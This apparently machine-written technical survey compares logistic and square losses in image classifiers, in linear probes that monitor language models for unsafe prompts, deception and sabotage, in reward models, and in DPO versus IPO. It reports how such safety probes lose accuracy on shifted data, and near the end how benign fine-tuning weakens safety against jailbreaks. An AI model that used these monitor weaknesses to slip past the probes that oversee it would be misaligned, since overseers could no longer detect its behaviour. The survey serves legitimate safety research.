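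They then trained image networks of several widths with cross-entropy, square loss and the two variants. On CIFAR-10, the widest network reached the collapsed pattern with all four losses after 800 epochs, and test accuracies averaged over three seeds were nearly identical. With narrower networks or shorter training, some losses did noticeably better than others. This may explain why class separation differed so much in Kornblith and colleagues' networks, whose training stopped well before a perfect fit.

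Collapse also makes logistic and square loss give the last layer's weights the same direction. With two classes, subtracting the overall mean from each training example's features and multiplying by its label (±1) gives the same vector for every example. The maximum-margin classifier (logistic loss) and the minimum-norm interpolator (square loss) both point along that vector. If the two networks still classify a new input differently, the cause must be the features that their earlier layers compute for it.

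The proof doesn't cover those features because it leaves out the inputs. In the role-play filter, suppose one network's last-layer feature is +1 for dangerous requests and −1 for harmless ones, while another's is +1 for role-play wording and −1 for plain wording. On the training data, both networks put every harmful prompt at +1 and every harmless one at −1, which is perfect collapse. But the first network puts a plainly worded dangerous request at +1, with the harmful prompts, while the second puts it at −1, with the harmless ones.

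Even ordinary test data don't follow the training pattern exactly. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran in which the features of test examples did not collapse. Zhou and colleagues limit their own conclusion to accuracy on ordinary test data and leave transfer and robustness to later work.

### How much the random seed changes

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

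They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "the judge thanked the clerk" does not imply "the clerk thanked the judge". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The models were much more consistent on most other kinds of sentence.

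According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that used the shortcut and those that did better lie in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Random differences in training had thus led the models to different kinds of solution, even though they all used the same loss.

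D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, where mean accuracy was 19.7%. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Large-scale pretraining reduced these disagreement rates to 6% and 25%.

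D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the starting weights for fine-tuning. They compared two of them closely. On images from the four camera types used in training, the two had similar calibration, meaning their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies about equally well. On images from a fifth type, their calibration differed markedly.

In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the seed seems to matter at least as much as the loss for a network's answer on a single image. Even the most similar pair of networks gave different answers on 13.9% of ordinary ImageNet images. The eight networks trained with each loss also voted, to average out some of the randomness. The largest disagreement between the votes for two losses was 11.5% of images, for cross-entropy and square loss. However, networks trained with the same loss made the same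 mistakes more often than networks trained with different losses.

On broad test sets, however, average accuracy varied little between seeds. Standard errors of about 0.1 points over eight networks imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points. The gaps between cross-entropy and square loss on the shifted images were 0.3 to 1.8 points, so most were larger than the typical variation between seeds. Seeds made a far larger difference on narrow tests, such as the swapped sentences or the pixelated images. A new style of attack on a content filter probably resembles a narrow test more than a broad one, because it changes prompts in one particular way.

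### What a fair comparison requires

The number of seeds needed depends on the test set. If accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference Δ between two losses takes about 16σ²/Δ² networks per loss, for an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.2-point difference on ordinary ImageNet images takes about five networks per loss, while detecting a one-point difference on D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images takes about 90. With one network per loss, two equally good losses would appear to differ by an average of 2.7 points on the pixelated images.

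Small test sets also add noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase data that Hui and Belkin also used. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited test set. Most of the apparent variation between its runs therefore came from the particular test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

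Each loss also needs its own tuning, because settings that suit one may work badly for another. Kornblith and colleagues tuned square loss on ImageNet and chose k = 9 and M = 60, which worked better than Hui and Belkin's values. They trained with square loss for 196 epochs and with plain cross-entropy for 146. In the CelebA experiments described earlier, the learning rate and weight penalty affected worst-group accuracy more than the loss did.

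Tuning on ordinary validation data is not enough to determine which settings work best on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a network's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two settings that tie on validation data could therefore behave differently on shifted data, so a comparison of losses is more convincing if it reports results for several good settings of each loss.

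Two studies from 2026 come close to these standards. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) tuned four losses separately and trained five networks with each loss on three datasets. They measured how well each network flagged images that belonged to none of its classes, which is similar to a filter recognising that a prompt is unlike its training data. Cross-entropy was the most consistent overall, although other losses were competitive in some settings. Each loss had its own method of scoring how unfamiliar an image was, and the researchers warn that the results do not isolate the effect of the loss.

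*Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) is closer to text filtering. It trained classifiers on construction accident reports and tested them on reports from three other sources. It chose the settings for each method using only the construction data and repeated the final training stage with ten seeds. Cross-entropy and two losses based on distances between examples gave similar average accuracy on the new sources. Results varied more between seeds on one of the three, a company's own reports, particularly with cross-entropy.

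Neither study included square loss, so the best-controlled comparison of it with cross-entropy on shifted data still seems to be Kornblith and colleagues' set of image tests. The two losses never differed by more than two points in those tests.

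## Linear probes that monitor language models

Linear probes match the theory of linear classifiers far better than image networks do, because a probe is a linear classifier on fixed features and often has more input activations than labelled examples. For instance, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on 800 medical statements in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Their largest model has 4,096 activations per layer, so κ is about 5.

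The training data for probes are also often linearly separable. Gao and colleagues tested this at 28 layers for each of six datasets, including hate speech and sarcastic headlines. A linear support vector machine classified every training example correctly in 152 of the 168 cases. Gao and colleagues treat this count as a rough guide because some runs had not converged. But a run with no training errors shows that the data are separable, so the true count is at least 152.

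*Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that logistic loss has no finite minimum on linearly separable data, so different optimisers may arrive at different probes. Gao and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which restores a finite solution, but that solution depends on the size of the penalty.

### Three ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression, the most common method in safety work, minimises logistic loss, usually with a penalty λ|w|² on the weight vector w. Ridge regression minimises square loss with the same penalty. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses ridge regression to detect environmental, social and governance topics in text. The third method, difference of class means, needs no optimisation. Its weight vector is μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples.

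A very strong penalty turns ridge regression into the difference of means. With the training inputs as the rows of X, the ridge solution is

w = (λI + XᵀX)⁻¹(z₁ + … + zₙ).

When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of XᵀX, the matrix in brackets is almost λI, so w is approximately the sum of the training vectors z divided by λ. Each z is a label times an input, so with n/2 examples in each class the sum is (n/2)(μ₊ − μ₋), which has the same direction as the difference of means. Logistic regression has the same limit, for the same reason that the two losses share their first training step.

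With unequal classes, the sum is n₊μ₊ − n₋μ₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. When there are few positive examples, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), this is close to the negative class mean with its sign reversed. Adding an unpenalised intercept solves this, because the limit is then the difference of means for any class sizes.

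With a weaker penalty, the ridge regression direction also depends on how much the activations vary. Along a principal direction with eigenvalue σ, ridge regression divides the sum of the training vectors by σ + λ, which reduces the weight on high-variance directions the most. With no penalty, an intercept and more examples than activations, the result is the linear discriminant analysis direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the within-class covariance. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proved that logistic regression finds the same direction when data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance, so logistic and square loss give the same direction in that case too.

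The strength of a ridge penalty depends on the scale of the activations as well as on λ. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses λ = 200 for its ridge probes. For a layer with 4,096 activations, each rescaled to variance 1, the non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX average at least 4,096, so a penalty of 200 would have little effect on most of the variation. If the activations had a much smaller scale, the same penalty could dominate.

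### Features that overlap with the one of interest

Marks and Tegmark recommend the difference of means because logistic regression can miss the direction in which a language model represents truth. On separable data, logistic regression moves towards the maximum-margin direction, which compensates for any unrelated feature that overlaps with truth.

In **Example D**, the activations for a statement are y(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8), where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The topic feature f is +1 for statements about cities and −1 for statements about companies, and it is unrelated to truth. The training vectors z are (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), in equal numbers. The difference of means points along (1, 0), the truth direction. Logistic and square loss both produce the direction (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the topic feature and gives every example the same margin.

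| New input | z | Margin, either loss | Margin, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic feature three times as strong, against the label | (−0.8, −2.4) | 1, right | −0.8, wrong |
| No topic feature, but a new one along the second coordinate | (1, 2) | −0.5, wrong | 1, right |

The trained probe is more robust than the difference of means when new data vary in the same way as the training data but more strongly, and less robust when they vary in a new way. The choice between logistic and square loss makes no difference here.

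Marks and Tegmark compared difference-of-means probes with logistic regression on three LLaMA-2 models. They trained the probes on one kind of simple statement, such as which country a city is in, and tested them on other kinds. The difference-of-means probes were less accurate than logistic regression on the smallest model and about as accurate on the two larger ones. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other kinds of statement.

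They also added each probe's direction to the model's activations to test whether this made the model label false statements as true and true ones as false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident in the wrong label as it normally is when that label is correct. When probes trained on city statements were used to make the 13-billion-parameter model label false statements as true, the effect was 0.77 with the difference of means and 0.13 with logistic regression. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.58 and 0.55. The difference of means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons, although the probes classified these statements with very similar accuracy. Similar accuracy on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that two probes have the same direction.

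### Seven safety benchmarks, one held out at a time

The broadest comparison on safety data is *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026). Sim and Park trained probes to separate safe from unsafe prompts on seven safety benchmarks, using nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. One type of probe scored each layer's activations with the difference of means, and another used penalised logistic regression. Both types then combined the layer scores with a separate logistic regression.

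Sim and Park used AUROC, which Fomin's study called AUC, to measure how well each probe ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a particular threshold separates unsafe prompts from safe ones well.

On new prompts from the benchmarks used in training, the difference-of-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.911 and the logistic probes 0.954. With thresholds that flagged 5% of safe prompts, they caught 57.4% and 74.7% of unsafe ones. Sim and Park then trained on six benchmarks at a time and tested on the seventh:

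| Held-out benchmark | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Mean | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The means are equal, but the methods differ by up to 0.078 on individual benchmarks, and each does better on some. A developer who tested on only one unfamiliar benchmark could easily misjudge which method is more robust.

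Sim and Park also measured how far apart the two classes' average scores were, relative to the spread within each class. Before comparing methods, they had chosen BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as a hard subset. When one of these was the held-out benchmark, the separation under logistic regression fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the held-out one. Under the difference of means, it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Overfitting probably inflates the 2.80, which was measured on the logistic probes' own training benchmarks, so the change of benchmark may not explain the whole drop.

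The result on familiar prompts also shows a limit of the Gaussian theory. The double-descent curves assume a mixture with equal variance in every direction. In that mixture, no method that starts without knowing the direction separating the classes can beat the sum of the training vectors, which for balanced classes is the difference of means. Logistic regression clearly beats the difference of means on these prompts, probably because the activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

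This experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss. The logistic probes rescaled every activation to variance 1, but the difference-of-means probes did not, and no probe used ridge regression. Logistic loss and squared loss both give the difference of means under a strong enough penalty, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of penalties. On that reading, a weak penalty did better than a very strong one on familiar prompts and equally well on unfamiliar ones.

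### The effect of tuning the penalty

Gao and colleagues' results show how much the penalty can matter. They compared three kinds of probe on six models and six datasets: logistic regression with a tuned penalty, logistic regression with a fixed penalty, and the difference of means. On average, the tuned penalty was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than the fixed one, while the fixed penalty was only 0.9 points more accurate than the difference of means. On the hate-speech dataset, accuracy averaged 76% with tuning and about 70% with each of the other two methods.

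Sim and Park also used this fixed penalty for each layer, as did Mishra and colleagues for their probes. The logistic probes in both studies might therefore have done better with tuning, at least on data similar to the training data. Gao and colleagues tested only on examples from the same datasets they trained on, so their results don't show whether tuning also helps when the data distribution shifts.

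Tuning the penalty also made the probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training examples, refitted each probe and compared the directions. The median cosine similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. The difference of means was more stable on average than either.

Mishra and colleagues tested how well probes work when the writing style changes. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had a language model rewrite them in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. They trained the probes to recognise correct answers using 400 questions in textbook style, then tested the probes on the other 100 in all four styles.

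The logistic probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on textbook style and 0.095 lower on the other three styles. For the difference-of-means probes, the drop was 0.075. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference-of-means probes scored 0.070 higher than the logistic probes. Their drop was smaller on all four models, although the gap was sometimes tiny and the 95% confidence interval for a single model's AUROC was about 0.12 wide.

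Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the logistic probe depend too much on textbook style. It seems more likely that the penalty was too weak, because increasing a ridge penalty eventually turns logistic regression into the difference of means, which did better.

The training data had a larger effect than the method. Training the logistic probe on a mixture of all four styles raised its AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061, about three times the difference between the two methods' average drops in AUROC. When Mishra and colleagues tested the textbook-trained logistic probe on two other collections of medical questions, AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. For one model, the best threshold on the probe's estimated probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, so a threshold set on textbook questions could be useless for clinical notes.

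### Deception probes and production probes

The best method for training a probe depends on the behaviour it detects and how it is tested. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them mainly on data unlike the training data. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the difference of means did, but was worse at detecting sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal partly to the data.

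The paper also summarises an earlier comparison by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Logistic regression was the best method in that comparison at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the methods did about equally well at separating deceptive responses from honest ones.

When deception probes are trained and tested on the same kind of data, a different loss can't improve them much. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), logistic probes trained and tested this way had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Any important effect of the loss would have to appear on data that differs from the training data.

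None of these comparisons includes a linear probe trained with square loss, except in the limit where it becomes the difference of means. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss, since its logistic and hinge-loss probes differ only in their loss. But on separable data, both losses lead to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks, so comparing them can't show what square loss would do.

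Many probes also stop training well before they reach any limit. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains its linear probes for sabotage and deception with logistic loss and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Validation loss often starts to rise while errors are still falling, so this rule tends to select an early checkpoint, when probes trained with logistic and square loss have had less time to diverge.

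Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used logistic loss in their experiments for Gemini. They trained their probes for 1,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, and saw at most mild overfitting. The theorem about gradient descent and the maximum-margin direction does not cover AdamW. They mainly compared ways of combining the scores of different tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The choice matters because harmful content may fill only a small part of a long prompt.

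Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the loss mattered for linear probes that score a conversation continuously while the model is responding. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the early part of a harmful conversation may be harmless. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens and weighted the loss towards the tokens that mattered most for the verdict. In tests, these changes were crucial to the probe's performance. They affect how much each token counts in the loss, whereas replacing logistic loss with square loss would change how the loss depends on the margin.

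### Running the sign test on a real probe

A developer can check whether the two losses would give the same unpenalised probe in three steps:

1. Record the activations for all n training prompts, processed as they are for the probe, and add a feature that always equals 1 for the intercept.
2. Compute the matrix XXᵀ of inner products between prompts and solve XXᵀβ = y.
3. Check whether yᵢβᵢ is positive for every prompt.

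If the developer has subtracted the average of the training activations, the constant feature is essential. The activation vectors then add up to zero, so the system in step 2 has no unique solution without the constant feature. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer for a few thousand prompts.

Most probes would probably fail because they have too few activations per training example. The number of negative values still shows how many examples square loss subtracts.

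The closest published check may be Gao and colleagues' test of separability, which shows whether logistic loss has a finite minimum. But a dataset can be separable and still fail the sign test, as Example A does.

The training scores of a ridge probe identify the examples that square loss subtracts. The ridge solution is a weighted sum of the training vectors, in which a vector z with margin m has weight (1 − m)/λ, so the weight is negative exactly when the training margin exceeds 1. Even if no margin exceeds 1, a logistic probe with a penalty may have a different direction from the ridge probe.

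*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) offers a suitable measure of how much the two probes would disagree in use, which a failed test does not show. The measure is a cosine between the probes' weight vectors that gives more importance to directions in which the data vary more. Computed on new prompts, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those prompts. In experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, a probe's similarity to one trained on a new dataset closely tracked the first probe's AUROC on that dataset.

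A developer could use the same measure to compare a logistic probe with a square-loss probe without labels for the new prompts. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and each probe's threshold is at its average score, a correlation of 0.95 means the two probes classify about one prompt in ten differently.

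## Reward models and language models trained with different losses

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, whereas a probe leaves the language model unchanged. Most reward models are language models with a linear layer on top, which turns the activations at the end of a response into a score. Developers usually train all of the reward model's weights, so the loss can affect its features as well as its final layer.

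### Scores from comparisons and scores from ratings

One way to train a reward model is to have annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that also serves to rank sports teams, turns the scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that an annotator prefers the first response:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training maximises the probability of the annotators' choices. For one comparison, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. This is logistic loss with g as the margin.

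Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that if the score is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The results for linear classifiers then apply, with each training vector z equal to one of these differences. Features that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel out, so a linear reward model learns nothing about them.

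Sun and colleagues also model each annotator as judging a response by its true value plus a personal bias. The Bradley-Terry formula is then exact if the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses being compared follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution gives a slightly different formula, which leads to a different loss.

The other common method is regression. Annotators rate each response separately, for example from 0 to 4, and training minimises the squared difference between score and rating. With a perfect fit, a response rated 4 scores exactly 3 above one rated 1. Bradley-Terry training sets no target for the gap between two scores, and its loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's.

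A developer can therefore discard every response that a regression model scores below a threshold such as 2, but can use Bradley-Terry scores only to compare responses to the same prompt.

According to Sun and colleagues, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough if a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a harmful response scores 0, a bland one 1 and an excellent one 3. A language model that is excellent half the time and harmful the other half averages 1.5, which is higher than the 1 averaged by a model that is always bland. Taking the square root of every score preserves the order, but the averages become 0.87 and 1, so the bland model now scores higher. Two reward models that agree on every comparison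 can therefore train language models to behave differently.

### A comparison on shared responses

The two methods need different labels, which makes them hard to compare fairly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They also chose the better of two responses and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

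The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, used these labels to train reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct when it gives the better response the higher score. In the Safety category, one response refuses an unsafe request and the other complies.

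Since the training data contained no unsafe content, the Safety category tests the reward models on shifted data.

| Training method | Safety accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness only | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Regression on all five qualities | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 94.6% | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.2% | 92.7% |

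On Safety, plain Bradley-Terry was 4.1 points less accurate than both regression on helpfulness and the margin version of Bradley-Terry. The Bradley-Terry variants therefore differed from each other as much as Bradley-Terry differed from regression. The order changed on reasoning tasks, where plain Bradley-Terry was the most accurate of the five at 97.9% and the margin version was the least accurate at 94.8%.

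Some of these differences could be due to chance. If Safety makes up about a quarter of RewardBench, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test prompts alone. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which biases all the scores somewhat upward.

### Changing a loss's shape or its information

A developer can change either the shape of a loss or the information it uses. Changing the shape means applying a different function to the same scores and labels, such as replacing log(1 + exp(−m)) with (1 − m)². More detailed labels or different examples would change the information. The comparison of logistic and square loss in linear classifiers varied only the shape.

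The Bradley-Terry variants mainly change the information. If s is 1, 2 or 3 for a response that is slightly better, better or much better, the losses are

- plain: log(1 + exp(−g)),
- margin: log(1 + exp(s − g)),
- scaled: s·log(1 + exp(−g)).

Unlike the plain version, the margin and scaled versions use the strength of the preference. All three have the same logistic shape, except that the margin version shifts it and the scaled version applies a multiplier.

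For a linear model that can rank every pair correctly, neither change would affect where training eventually ends up. When the gap g is large, the margin loss is approximately exp(s)·exp(−g), so both variants amount to importance weighting, whose effect under logistic loss disappears with enough training. Reward model training stops long before that point. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for one pass through the data because more passes led to overfitting and lower RewardBench scores.

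The weights matter during such a short run. When the gap is zero, the scaled loss gives a "much better" pair three times the gradient of a "slightly better" one, while the margin loss gives it only 1.3 times the gradient. At large gaps, the ratio for the margin loss rises to 7.4.

The starting point mattered about as much as the loss. When Wang and colleagues started from the helpfulness regression model instead of the original language model, plain Bradley-Terry reached 93.7% on Safety, 3.2 points higher with the same loss and preference data. From that starting point, the three variants differed by only 0.6 points. The regression model had already learned from the ratings, so starting from it also gave the final model more information.

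Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two methods matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Their results support this for overall accuracy. When both methods started from the original language model, their best versions scored 92.7% and 93.0%.

### Forty smaller models

Regression did much better in a later study of smaller models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the same ratings and preferences as the Nvidia study and tried ten learning rates per model for each method. The averages below are calculated from their published scores for individual models.

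| RewardBench category | Regression, mean accuracy | Bradley-Terry, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 75.9% | 61.1% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 73.5% |

Regression was more accurate than Bradley-Terry on Safety for 34 of the 40 models. Many of the Bradley-Terry models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned little that helped with this category.

However, the Chat results suggest that poor generalisation to safety data is not the main explanation. The difference between the methods was even larger on Chat, the easiest category, which pairs a good response to an ordinary request with a bad one. Falcon3-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 96.6% on Chat with regression and 50.6% with Bradley-Terry. A reward model that can't recognise a clearly better answer to an ordinary question has failed to train properly. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability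 with Bradley-Terry training.

The difference was smaller for some of the stronger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 87.8% on Safety with regression and 78.1% with Bradley-Terry. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the methods may do equally well at 70 billion parameters, which would fit the Nvidia results.

Several other differences between the methods favoured regression:

- **Labels.** Regression used five ratings for each response, or ten numbers per pair. Plain Bradley-Terry used only which response was better.
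- **Excluded pairs.** The preference data leave out pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference overall. These exclusions removed about 30% of the original pairs.
- **Length of training.** Regression models trained for two passes through the data, and Bradley-Terry models for one.
- **Use of preferences.** The regression models gave five scores per response. To combine them, the researchers chose the weights that best predicted a held-out set of preferences, so the regression models benefited from both kinds of label.

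The held-out set had only 352 pairs, and the researchers also used it to select the Bradley-Terry checkpoints. At 65% accuracy, a score on 352 pairs has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the selected checkpoints may often not have been the best ones.

Simply converting the ratings into preferences would not make the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the resulting Bradley-Terry models were comparatively weak. One reason may be that ratings do not capture small differences. In nearly half of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

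A developer could isolate the effect of the loss's shape by training one reward model with log(1 + exp(−g)) and another with (1 − g)² on the same preference pairs. Neither study makes this comparison.

The choice of starting model also had a large effect. With regression, a reward model built from the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7% on Safety, while one built from its instruction-tuned version scored 84.6%. This gap of about 20 points is larger than the average gap between the two training methods. Much of the reward models' accuracy on refusals of unsafe requests probably came from the language model's earlier training, since the reward data contained no unsafe content.

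### Training directly on preferences

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the language model on preferences directly. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO uses logistic loss, while identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed later that year, uses square loss.

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to maximise the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference is normally a copy of the language model from before this stage of training, and KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from it. For a given reward function r, the best language model assigns response y the probability

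π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z,

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ·log Z. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Training therefore needs only the log-ratio gap

h = log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)),

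where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. If h = 5, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148.

The two losses are

- DPO: log(1 + exp(−τh)),
- IPO: (h − 1/(2τ))².

DPO is logistic loss with margin τh. IPO is proportional to square loss with margin 2τh, and is zero when h = 1/(2τ). Both use the same preferences and reference model, so switching between them changes only the shape of the loss.

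### Unlimited gaps and finite targets

DPO and IPO differ most when annotators agree. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first of two responses, the average DPO loss is lowest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/τ, and the average IPO loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). The table uses τ = 0.1. Its last two columns assume that only two responses are possible and that the reference model gives each a probability of 50%.

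| Annotators preferring the first response | Best h, DPO | Best h, IPO | Probability of the other response, DPO | Probability of the other response, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 90% | 22 | 4 | below one in a billion | 1.8% |
| 100% | no limit | 5 | approaches 0 | 0.7% |

With DPO, unanimous preferences push the gap up without limit, because the loss keeps falling as h grows. The reference model term does not prevent this, because it only shifts the gap by a fixed amount.

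A typical dataset contains each pair once, with a single label, even if annotators disagreed. Most preferences therefore enter the loss as unanimous. Wang and colleagues, for example, had three to five people judge most pairs but combined their answers into one preference before training. With one label per pair, DPO has no finite minimum if the language model can rank every training pair correctly, just like logistic loss on separable data.

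Real training runs are short, but the two losses can still behave differently early in training. With τ = 0.1, IPO reaches its target for a unanimous pair when the gap h is 5, while DPO is still pushing the gap up with about three quarters of its initial strength.

A finite target can improve safety by limiting the effect of a mistaken or disputed label, because one annotator's choice can't drive a response's probability to almost zero. It can also reduce safety by leaving a harmful response too likely. If the reference model gives a harmful response a probability of 99% and a refusal 1%, multiplying the odds of the refusal by 148 still leaves the harmful response at 40%. DPO would keep reducing that probability as long as training continued.

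Neither loss controls responses that are missing from the comparison. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 40%, the rejected response 40% and a third response 20%. Training could change these to about 79.5%, 0.5% and 20%, or to about 1.5%, 0.01% and 98.5%. The difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses is close to 5 in both cases, so each loss has almost the same value for both outcomes, even though the third response might be harmful. Which outcome training reaches depends on the network, the optimiser and how the other training examples affect the third response.

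The theory of linear models suggests conditions under which switching from DPO to IPO would matter little. If training changes the parameters only slightly, h is approximately linear in those changes, and it starts at zero for every pair because the language model starts as the reference. With enough effective dimensions per preference pair, every pair would pass the sign test from the earlier section, and both losses would change the parameters in the same direction. The size of the change would still differ, which matters for a language model because a larger change in the same direction produces different probabilities.

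A fair comparison would also need a separate learning rate for each loss. At the start of training with τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is 200 times as steep as the DPO loss. Adam largely corrects for such differences in scale, but plain gradient descent does not.

### Six training objectives compared

The most relevant recent experiment includes DPO but not IPO. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on harmless tasks and measured how much this weakened their safety. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. They trained the models on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

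The researchers compared six objectives:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses cross-entropy to make the correct response more likely.
- **KL-regularised fine-tuning** adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.
- **DPO** uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines supervised fine-tuning with a logistic loss on such pairs.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** marks training prompts with a label such as safe or unsafe.
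- **Inoculation prompting** adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it.

They then tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They used a separate classifier to measure how often the attacks succeeded.

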